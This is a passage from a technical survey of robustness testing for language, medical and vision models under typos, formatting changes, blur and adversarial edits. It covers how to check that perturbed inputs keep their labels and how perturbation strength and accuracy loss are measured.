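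*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. The user lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes three types of test for each. The simplest type checks short examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding an insult to the complaint, which should not make the model judge it more positive. Moradi and Samwald point out that many of these tests require users to write examples from scratch, which takes time and imagination.

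*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which applies a similar distinction to large language models. Its invariance tests make harmless edits, such as typos and changes of case, and count a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. Its other tests use pairs of texts in which a person has changed a few words so that the right answer changes, such as "gripping" to "tedious" in a film review. Testers need both, because a model that always gives the same answer is unaffected by harmless edits. Harmless edits are easy to automate, but the pairs need human writers, and HELM had them for only two of its tasks.

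Moradi and Samwald tested fourteen perturbations on five tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 for one task, sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a distance or a place. Each question had at most one edit.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Common misspelling | Repeated word | Changed word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 89.3 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 76.3 | 60.5 | 88.7 | 78.5 |
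| XLNet | 92.0 | 76.5 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 83.1 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 74.7 | 61.9 | 82.8 | 62.9 |

ELMo, the oldest design, represents each word using its characters instead of larger tokens. It lost an average of 8.8 points across the seven character edits, about half as much as the other models. This fits the explanation based on tokens, although ELMo also had a lower score before the edits and still scored slightly below the others after a keyboard slip. XLNet was the most robust to changes in word order, probably because it was trained to predict words in many different orders.

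Common misspellings did far more harm than random slips. One plausible reason is that a random slip often hits an unimportant word, while the misspelling operator can only alter words on its list, and those words are more likely to matter. Making more edits added little harm. RoBERTa's average loss from character edits rose from 17.1 points with one edit to 18.9 with up to four, though short questions may have received fewer than four.

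### Why some edits do more harm

In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues asked whether the harm a perturbation does depends on how easily a model can learn to recognise it. They call this property learnability and measure it as follows:

1. Take a set of texts, such as film reviews, and give each one a label of 0 or 1 at random, ignoring its content.
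2. Perturb each text labelled 1 with probability p, and leave all the texts labelled 0 alone.
3. Train the model to predict the labels. Since they are random, the perturbation is the only useful clue.
4. Take new texts labelled 1 and subtract the model's accuracy on the unaltered versions from its accuracy on the perturbed ones.

The difference is near zero if the model has learned nothing about the perturbation and near one if it recognises the perturbation perfectly. Every model could recognise the perturbations perfectly when p was 1, so the informative cases are those with a small p, where the model is given only a few perturbed texts. Zhang and colleagues varied p from 0.001 to 1 and combined the results into one value for each model and perturbation.

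They then trained the models normally, on clean text with the real labels, and measured how much each of eight perturbations reduced accuracy. Perturbations that were easier to recognise tended to reduce it more. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 for film reviews, −0.82 for reviews of businesses and −0.70 for pairs of questions. Look-alike characters and "leet", which turns "quiet" into "qui3t", were the easiest to recognise on average. Misplaced spaces and shuffled words were among the hardest.

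A model does worst on the changes it learns fastest. If it can easily tell a perturbed text from a clean one, it represents the two differently, and the rest of its computation starts from an unfamiliar representation. Zhang and colleagues suggest tokenisation as a likely cause, since leet breaks up many words while an extra space disturbs few. They do not claim to have shown that learnability itself causes the loss in performance. Both learnability and the loss could result from how far an edit moves the text from the model's usual input.

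Adding perturbed texts to the training data helped most with the perturbations that were easy to learn, so a developer who trains on misplaced spaces may gain little. The four models tested were BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and an older recurrent network, and the same correlations may not hold for today's much larger models.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger models still have these problems, using GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It alters words and spacing, puts extra characters around the prompt, adds context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and uses GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions. The table gives clean accuracy, averaged over the six benchmarks, and the points lost under four of the perturbations. A negative number is a gain.

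| Model | Clean | Typos | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks around the prompt | Changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −1.8 |

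Typos made every model perform worse, and larger models held up only slightly better. By default, though, each word had a 50% chance of a typo, so a ten-word question would contain about five, which is more than most people would make. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its results do not show how well it would do if it reasoned through the questions first.

Tran cites 12% as the largest loss, a figure from an earlier version of the paper. In the current version the largest loss is about 21%, which matches the bottom row, where the prompt has five quotation marks on either side. That perturbation looks more like a fault in the software that assembles prompts than something a user would type.

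Some of these losses are probably failures to answer in the required form. The scoring program accepted only a letter placed between two answer tags. When the prompt also included worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.1% on clean questions and 10.7% with the quotation marks. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model either systematically chose wrong answers or, more likely, often failed to give a letter that the program could read. A separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 left out questions where the program found no answer. Typos, missing function words and extra spaces then lowered scores by 2.8 points on average, compared with about 5.1 in the main results, although the two averages may weight the benchmarks differently. Wrong answers and unreadable answers both matter for an application that needs a fixed format, but they require different fixes.

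Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced the loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

Combining perturbations could do much more harm than applying one alone. On one benchmark, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the size of the drop depended on which edit came first.

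The perturbations also changed the models' rankings. The 63% that Tran quotes is the share of cases in which a single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in any way, not the share in which a given pair swapped places. Rank correlation measures how large the changes were. It is 1 when the order is identical and 0.94 when two neighbours in a list of six swap places. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, only slightly more disruption than one such swap. Line breaks around the prompt gave 0.63, which is enough to make a leaderboard unreliable.

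### How much of the score depends on wording?

Romanou and colleagues also separate questions that a model finds hard from questions whose result depends on their wording. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 otherwise. The variance of Y has two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part is positive only when the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. Its share of the total is the brittleness score. Suppose a model sees four questions in four versions each:

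| Question | Versions answered correctly | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |

The model is right 10 times out of 16, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234. The average variance within a question is 0.25/4 ≈ 0.063, so the brittleness score is 0.063/0.234, or about 27%. In the experiment, the score was roughly 50% for most open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones.

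The score depends on the chosen perturbations, and a harsher set would raise it without any change in the model, so it does not mean that half of a model's correct answers are luck. Each model also answered each version only once, so any variation in its answers to identical prompts counts as brittleness too. Repeated runs of the same version would separate the two.

### Code and arithmetic

The largest losses occurred when models had to write programs. Llama-3.3-70B solved 47.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but only 1.8% on average after edits to words and spacing. Qwen3-32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied the edits into their programs. If the prompt split the variable name "number" into "numbe r", the program did too and would not run.

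The models did fail, since a person would see what the task was and repair the name, but the test is weak evidence about whether they understood the problem. HumanEval prompts contain both code and an English description, and a programmer's tools would flag a broken variable name. A more realistic test would put the typos in the description and leave the code alone. Legal documents need similar care, because defined terms and clause numbers have to match exactly, while a client's question about them can be as untidy as any other message.

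On primary-school arithmetic problems, extra characters around the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Added context, such as a persona, raised Llama's accuracy to 65.6% and lowered Qwen's to 53.7%. A prompt format that suits one model may therefore not suit its replacement.

### Messages from patients

A typo in a patient's message to a clinic may change the advice a model gives. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, on patients' messages altered in ways that should not affect treatment. The messages included questions about cancer care and posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often test such models on medical exam questions but then use them for different tasks, such as judging how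 serious a case is.

Each perturbation stood for a group of patients or a technical fault. Typos and extra spaces represented formatting errors and people with limited English or little computer experience. Hesitant wording represented people with health anxiety, and "colourful" wording represented people who express themselves dramatically. Other versions changed or removed the patient's gender. For each reply, the researchers recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

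Because the models answer with some randomness, their advice can change even when the message does not. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore ran the original messages several times and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. The table shows the remaining changes for the first question, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
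|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The second column matters more for safety. Lower-case text changed the advice less often than typos did, but it added more than twice as many of the dangerous errors shown in that column. Overall accuracy hardly changed on these messages, presumably because errors in the other direction became rarer. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

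The results for tone are less certain than those for spacing and case. Llama-3-8B wrote the colourful and hesitant versions, was one of the models under test, and classified all the replies. Its colourful rewrites were on average at least about a tenth longer than the originals, and the added words may have changed how ill the patient seemed. The researchers checked its work by hand, and they plan to use messages written by people. That would also improve the test for limited English, because people learning the language make consistent mistakes with tenses and word choice rather than random typos.

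In a second experiment, models diagnosed about 1,300 cases, either from a written summary or in a simulated conversation. Every perturbation reduced accuracy, by about 7% on average. The losses ranged from 5.2% for exclamation marks in the written summaries to 9.1% for extra spaces in longer conversations. They were similar even for very different edits: changing the patient's gender reduced accuracy as much as putting the text into lower case. The models may be equally sensitive to all the edits, but some other difference between the original run and the later ones could produce the same pattern. Repeating the run on the unaltered cases would help distinguish these explanations.

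### When is a typo a typo?

Several of these experiments include typing errors, but they do not test the same thing.

| Work | What the typing errors are |
|---|---|
| Moradi and Samwald | At most one edited word in each text, with separate scores for inserted, missing, swapped and neighbouring letters |
| Romanou and colleagues | Simulated typos, with a 50% chance for each word |
| Tran | Separate operators for random errors, simulated human slips and errors written by a language model |

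Comparing the results is therefore risky. Simulated human slips lowered scores on a science benchmark by about 2.3 points in Tran's preliminary results, while typos lowered the scores of the models Romanou and colleagues tested by between 4 and 9 points. The studies differ in their edits as well as their models and questions, and the word "typos" doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

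Tran built the software library *perturber* to deal with this. It contains 68 perturbations in 11 families, each with a fixed name, definition and settings that research teams can cite. All are exactly reproducible except the paraphrases and other rewrites that need a language model. The library also includes versions of ten Brittlebench perturbations, so users can compare results with that benchmark.

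Some families go beyond ordinary prose. One reorders the fields in a JSON schema, a formal description of the output that a program expects. Both versions of the schema accept the same data, but a model that must fill in the fields in order may now give its answer before its reasoning. Another family adds hidden instructions to test security. Tran marks these as unsuitable for ordinary robustness tests because they change more than the surface of the text.

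Shared definitions only make an edit reproducible. Two laboratories can run the same typo operator and still learn little about how a model would perform at a particular clinic if the clinic's patients make different mistakes. The clinic would need to compare the operator's output with a sample of real messages and adjust the settings to match.

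## How can one tell that a perturbed input still has its original label?

Changing one letter turns "the drug is now recommended" into "the drug is not recommended", which reverses the correct answer to whether doctors should prescribe it. A tester who reuses the original label will count the new correct answer as an error, and will call a model robust if its answer stays the same. Perturbations of images and recordings more often remove the information needed to determine the label. If blur wipes a small tumour out of a scan, or noise covers the number in "take fifteen milligrams", nobody can do more than guess the original answer, so a changed answer isn't a failure.

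Even a few perturbed inputs whose correct label has changed can distort a test result. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edits to questions that a model answered correctly, and 50 of the edits change the right answer. The model gives the new right answer to all 50 of those questions and makes mistakes on 50 of the other 950. The tester sees 100 changed answers, half of which are correct, although 95% of the edits kept the right answer the same. Adversarial perturbations make this worse because the attacker searches for edits that change the model's answer, and an edit that changes the right answer often changes the model's answer too.

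Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define an input as valid if a person who knows the field can confidently give it one of the task's labels. An image of a 5 that has been distorted to look like a 6 is therefore valid but has lost its original label. An input also doesn't have to be realistic to be valid, since a bright green dog is still recognisably a dog.

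### Asking people

The most direct check is to show people the perturbed inputs and ask them for the label. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether texts were positive or negative, including texts altered by nine attack methods. They gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The fair baseline for the altered texts is 88.8%, because people sometimes disagreed with the dataset even on the originals. For five of the nine methods, people gave the wrong label to more than a quarter of the altered texts.

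To find out whether a perturbed input still has its original label, a tester should ask human reviewers to label it, rather than ask them whether its meaning has changed. Changing a detail in one sentence can alter a text's meaning without altering its label. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), human reviewers found that only 11% of a set of adversarial texts had kept their meaning, but the texts averaged six sentences, so more of them may have kept their label.

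Human checks are also slow and expensive. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) needed 364 participants to have two people assess each image, and Qiu and colleagues had people check 5,000 image-text pairs for a multimodal benchmark. Some inputs also require experts, such as radiologists for blurred X-rays, whereas online volunteers can recognise digits.

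### Severity limits measured on people

Testers can avoid checking every input by measuring once how strong a perturbation can get before people start to make mistakes. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) did this for eight perturbations with about 2,000 online participants. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car". Five people labelled each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture, because someone who has seen the clean version already knows what to look for.

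To put all the perturbations on one scale, Hu and colleagues calculated the visual change in each picture:

Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, with 1 meaning no damage. The researchers set Δ to 0 for changes that people cannot see or that improve the picture. They sorted the pictures by Δ and estimated the value at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. The table shows some of these limits for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs.

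| Perturbation | Limit on ImageNet | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People tolerate much less compression in tiny photographs, so testers can't transfer a limit from one collection to another. Within ImageNet, however, random subsets gave consistent results. Hu and colleagues also compared the limits with the severities in ImageNet-C. The benchmark's brightness changes exceed what people tolerate, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stay below that limit. Some of its brightness test may therefore be unfair, and its noise test leaves out pictures that people can still recognise.

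Hu and colleagues required models to do as well on pictures perturbed within these limits as on the originals. None of the 13 models they tested met this requirement with 95% confidence, although some came close. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%.

Such a limit describes an average, so it can be too generous for a small, distant car and too strict for one that fills the picture. It also depends on the task, because a blur that leaves a car recognisable can make its number plate unreadable. A study with few participants detects only large drops in accuracy, so it will tend to set the limit too high. The short viewing time tends to make the limit too low, since people would probably recognise more if they could look for longer.

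Repeating the experiment for every perturbation is expensive. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) identifies groups of perturbations that affect people in similar ways, which can reduce the number of measurements needed.

### Similarity scores

For text, researchers often automate the check with a similarity score. A neural network converts each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the software compares the vectors from before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The software keeps an edit only if its score is above a chosen threshold.

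In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two methods that replace words with supposed synonyms until a model's prediction changes. One of them, TextFooler, turned "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's prediction switched from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the new phrase negative.

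Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the other method's averaged 2.70. The question did not use the word "similar", because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset, after its similarity thresholds were raised to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and a grammar checker was added. The thresholds were chosen so that people agreed, on average, that the perturbed texts kept their meaning. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference, so most of the fall came from the higher thresholds.

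A similarity threshold set for synonyms may not work for other edits. "The drug is now recommended" and "the drug is not recommended" differ by only one word, so they could get a high similarity score. Even a perfect measure of meaning would not always show whether the label still holds. Replacing "why" with "wherefore", an example from Morris and colleagues, keeps the meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from an older form. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls measuring sentence similarity an open problem and compares each attack's success rate with the rate that human annotators confirm.

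Similarity scores for images have the same weakness. A tumour of 20 × 20 pixels covers about 0.15% of a 512 × 512 pixel scan. Painting healthy tissue over it would barely change a score averaged over the whole scan, while a slight increase in brightness changes almost every pixel without hiding anything. Cui and colleagues used bands of structural similarity to set the severity of their medical perturbations, but these bands cannot guarantee that the structure that determines the label is still visible.

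### Trained validators

A validator is a program that tries to recognise invalid inputs. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that use a network trained to compress and reconstruct images like those the tested model learned from. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately, so the validator rejects an image when its reconstruction is poor.

Riccio and Tonella used five generators to produce images that classifiers got wrong, and asked 220 people to label them. Automated validators agreed with people about whether an image was valid in 78% of cases. One generator often left the background of handwritten digits less than fully black, and the validators rejected about two thirds of its images although people could read them. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including some that people thought showed no real object.

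Validators also can't detect whether a valid image has kept its label. One generator started from house-number images showing a 5. People accepted 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Across all five generators, 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label on average. These images were adversarial, and ordinary blur or noise would probably turn far fewer digits into other digits.

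### Other models as judges

A tester can also ask other models to answer the perturbed question. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this check when testing decision models, which return a choice, a yes-or-no judgment or a score instead of written text. Two outside models answered each perturbed question without seeing the reference answer, and the perturbation passed only if both answers matched it. For text, the two outside models were GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

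Lan and colleagues built the adversarial text edits to make one model, Jev, fail, then tested five other models on the same edits. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one edit caused a wrong answer, first for all edits and then for only those that passed the check.

| Model | All edits | Edits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
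| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The check removed between about 40% and 75% of the apparent failures and changed the ranking of the models. Among the five models that the edits were not built on, Bosun had the lowest failure rate before the check and the highest after it, because a larger share of its failures were on edited questions that the judges could still answer correctly.

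This problem arises with ordinary image perturbations as well as adversarial edits. Lan and colleagues also applied five ordinary perturbations, using Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 mini as judges. For the model Imajev-4B, the failure rate under defocus blur fell from 40.0% to 14.8% after the judges' check, and under reduced resolution from 33.2% to 10.8%. For brightness it fell only from 10.0% to 6.8%. This makes sense because many of the questions involve reading small print in screenshots and tables, which blur can make illegible but which usually stays readable when the brightness changes.

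Some failures were clearly model errors, because the correct answer had not changed. One picture showed parcels labelled 0.5 kg and 4.9 kg, and the question was how many weighed at most 0.7 kg. Mild blur changed Imajev-4B's answer from one to zero, while several other models still counted correctly. In a film review, changing "awful" to "aiful" made Jev call the review positive. Unlike changing "now" to "not", which also replaces one letter, this edit doesn't change the correct label.

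Judges can also compare the original and altered inputs directly. In *VLTest* (2026), a judge sees both inputs and the original's reference answer, then marks the answer as preserved or changed, marks the altered input as invalid, or abstains. The judge does not see the tested model's answer, which could influence its decision. Comparing versions is easier than solving the problem from scratch, so the judge should reject fewer inputs just because they are hard. But a judge that knows the original scan showed a tumour may be too willing to find one in a blurred copy. Lan and colleagues' judges were not told the original answer, so it could not bias them in this way.

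Either kind of judge needs to be checked against human judgments. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey from another field, recommends using one model family to generate texts and another to judge them, and reporting how often the judge makes each kind of mistake on a human-labelled sample.

That sample must also include edits that change the answer, such as the human-written pairs in HELM. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that labels taken from the way items were generated can be correct and still useless for validating a judge. For example, a judge that always answers "preserved" will get a perfect score if it is tested only on harmless typos.

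### What a strict check throws away

A check that removes bad inputs can also remove good ones. The judges in *DecisionRobust* may miss the reference answer because the edited question no longer supports it, or because they cannot do the task. This ambiguity matters most for the questions about market prices. Jev's failure rate on them fell from 85.9% to 19.7% after the check, but forecasting a price is hard even from unaltered data. Running the judges on the original questions would show how often they miss the reference answer when nothing has been edited.

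Lan and colleagues keep the number of questions the same in both calculations, so a question with no approved edits still counts as one the model got right. The checked failure rate therefore cannot be higher than the raw one. If every edit that passed the check really kept its label, the true failure rate lies between the checked and raw rates, which are 22.5% and 38.9% for Bosun and 12.5% and 48.8% for AutoTrust. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which system is more robust.

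Strict human checks have a similar effect. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), five people labelled each adversarial text that reached the human check. A text stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original. Filtering removed an average of 86% of the altered film reviews across the attack methods. Many of these were presumably bad edits, but the rule also removes difficult texts with correct labels. Suppose each reader independently has an 80% chance of giving the right label. The probability that at least four out of five do so is

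5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74

so the rule would discard about a quarter of such texts. At a 95% chance per reader, it would discard only about 2%.

A check that discards hard but still recognisable inputs can make a model look better than it is. Suppose people can still recognise 900 blurred photographs, but a strict check keeps only the 700 easiest. A model that gets 665 of these right scores 95%. If it also gets 100 of the 200 discarded photographs right, its accuracy on all 900 is 85%. A tester can detect this problem by having people label a random sample of the discarded inputs.

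### When the answer should be "cannot tell"

When a perturbation destroys the evidence for the original label, the input is often still worth keeping as a test. Blurred scans and garbled calls also occur in real use, and the correct response is to ask for another scan or ask the caller to repeat the sentence. A model that reports "no tumour" on an unreadable scan may do more harm than one that makes occasional mistakes on clear scans. The usual scoring against the original label can also give credit for guessing, because a model that always answers "tumour" is marked correct on every scan originally labelled "tumour", however strong the blur is.

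To find unrecognizable inputs, the tester must let people say that they can't tell. Riccio and Tonella's participants could answer that a picture showed no digit at all. Hu and colleagues' participants had to choose between "car" and "not car", so someone who couldn't tell had to guess and could be right by chance. If 10% of the pictures were unreadable and people guessed evenly, only about 5% of the answers would be wrong, half the true share of unreadable pictures.

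The tester can then relabel the unreadable inputs as "cannot tell" and measure how often the model declines to answer them and how often it declines to answer readable ones. Both measures are necessary because a model that always declines would be perfect on the first and useless in a clinic. The model also needs a way to decline, so a classifier that can only output "tumour" or "no tumour" needs a third option or a rule that sends its less confident answers to a doctor.

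A listener can often work out a masked word from the rest of the sentence. If noise covers the middle of "heating" in "turn off the heating", the listener can probably still identify the word, but the same noise over "fifteen" in "take fifteen milligrams" could make "fifty" equally plausible. Word error rate counts a wrong guess and a marked gap as one error each, so a tester who wants recognisers to mark unclear words instead of guessing needs to score marked gaps separately.

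People do not always agree about which inputs are unreadable. Riccio and Tonella discarded images when their two assessors disagreed about validity. For house numbers, this removed between 24% and 32% of the images, depending on the generator. Keeping such images as a separate group would show how a model behaves when people disagree. If three out of five radiologists can still see the tumour, the tester could report that share with the result instead of classifying the scan as readable or unreadable.

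## How are the strength of a perturbation and the loss it causes measured?

Once the labels are settled, a tester has to measure how much a perturbation changed the inputs and how much worse the model did on them. Researchers measure each in several ways, and the choice of measure can determine which of two models looks more robust.

### The strength of a perturbation

Becker and colleagues compared altered photographs with their originals and averaged the differences for every perturbation at every severity level. They used three measures.

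The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If MSE is the average squared difference between two pictures' pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE)

in decibels. A typical error of 0.1 per pixel gives 20 dB, and doubling the error lowers the result by 6 dB, so a lower PSNR means a stronger perturbation.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures, x and y:

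SSIM = (2μxμy + c₁)(2σxy + c₂) / ((μx² + μy² + c₁)(σx² + σy² + c₂))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the brightness in a window. The covariance σxy is high when the two images are light and dark in the same places, and the small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 when the images are identical.

The third measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), runs both pictures through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Despite its name, LPIPS measures difference, so identical pictures score 0.

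The table shows the average PSNR in decibels for four operators. A value of 50 means that the picture did not measurably change.

| Operator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatter | 38.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| "Gaussian blur" from ImageNet-C | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| "Gaussian blur" from image-quality research | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

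For spatter, the typical pixel error grows about fivefold from level 1 to level 2, but only by about 30% from level 2 to level 3. Elastic distortion is strongest at level 2, because the lower levels can shift the whole picture further than the higher ones. A model that does better on elastic distortion at level 3 than at level 2 does so because level 3 is the easier test.

Level 1 of the image-quality version of Gaussian blur leaves the image unchanged, and its level 3 is about as strong as level 1 of the ImageNet-C version. LPIPS is similar for these two levels, at 0.161 for the image-quality version and 0.171 for the ImageNet-C version, but 1 − SSIM is 0.081 and 0.003 respectively. The software probably computed SSIM with different settings for the two collections, which would make SSIM values not comparable between them.

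Becker and colleagues also provide software that matches operators by measured strength instead of level number. They say their measures describe distortion and don't predict how hard a picture is to recognise. Operators of equal strength are therefore not necessarily equally difficult. A rough comparison of their measurements with AlexNet's error rates on ImageNet-C, listed in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), illustrates this. It is rough because the strengths come from photographs in COCO, an object-detection dataset, and the errors from ImageNet. All the figures below are averages over the five levels.

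| Perturbation | PSNR | LPIPS | AlexNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 16.2 dB | 0.50 | 89% |
| Brightness | 14.2 dB | 0.15 | 56% |
| Fog | 12.6 dB | 0.30 | 82% |
| JPEG compression | 26.4 dB | 0.31 | 61% |

Brightening changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise does, yet AlexNet makes far fewer errors on the brightened pictures than on the noisy ones. LPIPS correctly rates the noise as stronger, but it rates fog and compression as equally strong, although AlexNet's error rate is 21 percentage points higher on foggy pictures than on compressed ones.

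### Fifty-nine operators and four detectors

Becker and colleagues built COCO-Degradation, a benchmark that combines 19 operators from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 from image-quality research and 16 simulated camera and system faults. Applying each operator at five levels to 5,000 COCO photographs gives 1,475,000 altered images. They mainly tested YOLOv10, and used YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR to check that the trends were not specific to one design. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them.

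The published results are heat maps and curves of each detector's loss, without a table of values. They show that operators from different sources can cause very different losses at the same level. Detectors can also stay fairly stable up to level 5 and then fail sharply under stronger distortion. Most operators have no setting beyond level 5, so a standard test would miss such a failure. *Benchmarking robustness in object detection*, an earlier benchmark that applied ImageNet-C's perturbations to detection, does give precise figures, reporting that standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance.

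The strength measurements also show that some operators probably don't work as intended. Five of the 24 from image-quality research, including impulse noise and a colour shift, caused no measurable change at any level. If the detector tests used the same code, a detector would lose nothing on these five and look robust. Another operator, a linear change of contrast, had a PSNR of 0.9 dB at levels 1, 2 and 4 but more than 30 dB at levels 3 and 5. The lower value means a typical error of 0.9 of the full pixel range, almost as large as swapping black and white everywhere. A software fault seems more likely than a contrast change of that size. Measuring strength before testing any model is an easy way to catch such faults.

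### Accuracy, drops and shares

Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 90% on clean inputs to 72% on perturbed ones, and model B's from 80% to 70%. With C for clean accuracy and P for accuracy under perturbation, the simplest scores are:

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under perturbation | P | 72% | 70% | A |
| Absolute drop | C − P | 18 points | 10 points | B |
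| Relative drop | (C − P)/C | 20% | 12.5% | B |
| Share retained | P/C | 80% | 87.5% | B |

A is more accurate under perturbation, but B loses less accuracy, both in percentage points and as a share of its original accuracy. A is still the better choice for a buyer who expects conditions like those in the test. If a share q of the inputs is perturbed, A's accuracy is 90 − 18q and B's is 80 − 10q, so A is more accurate at every value of q from 0 to 1.

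B's smaller loss matters if conditions could be harsher than in the test. The models would tie at 67.5% if harsher conditions made both losses 1.25 times as large, and B would lead 60% to 54% if both losses doubled.

The same researchers may use different scores in different papers. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) use the absolute drop because industrial users usually estimate robustness that way. They add that two models' drops are comparable only if their clean accuracies are similar, so this score can't be used to compare A and B. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), the same three researchers define robustness as the share retained.

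The share of accuracy retained can make weak models look more robust than they are, because guessing produces some correct answers. On questions with four options, a model whose accuracy falls from 35% to 30% retains 86% of it. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the model has lost half of its lead over guessing.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to average over perturbations of unequal difficulty, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate under perturbation c at severity s, and E(clean) its error rate on unaltered photographs. The corruption error is

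CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summed over s = 1 to 5

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a higher score means more errors than AlexNet. The relative form subtracts the clean error rate first, so it compares losses:

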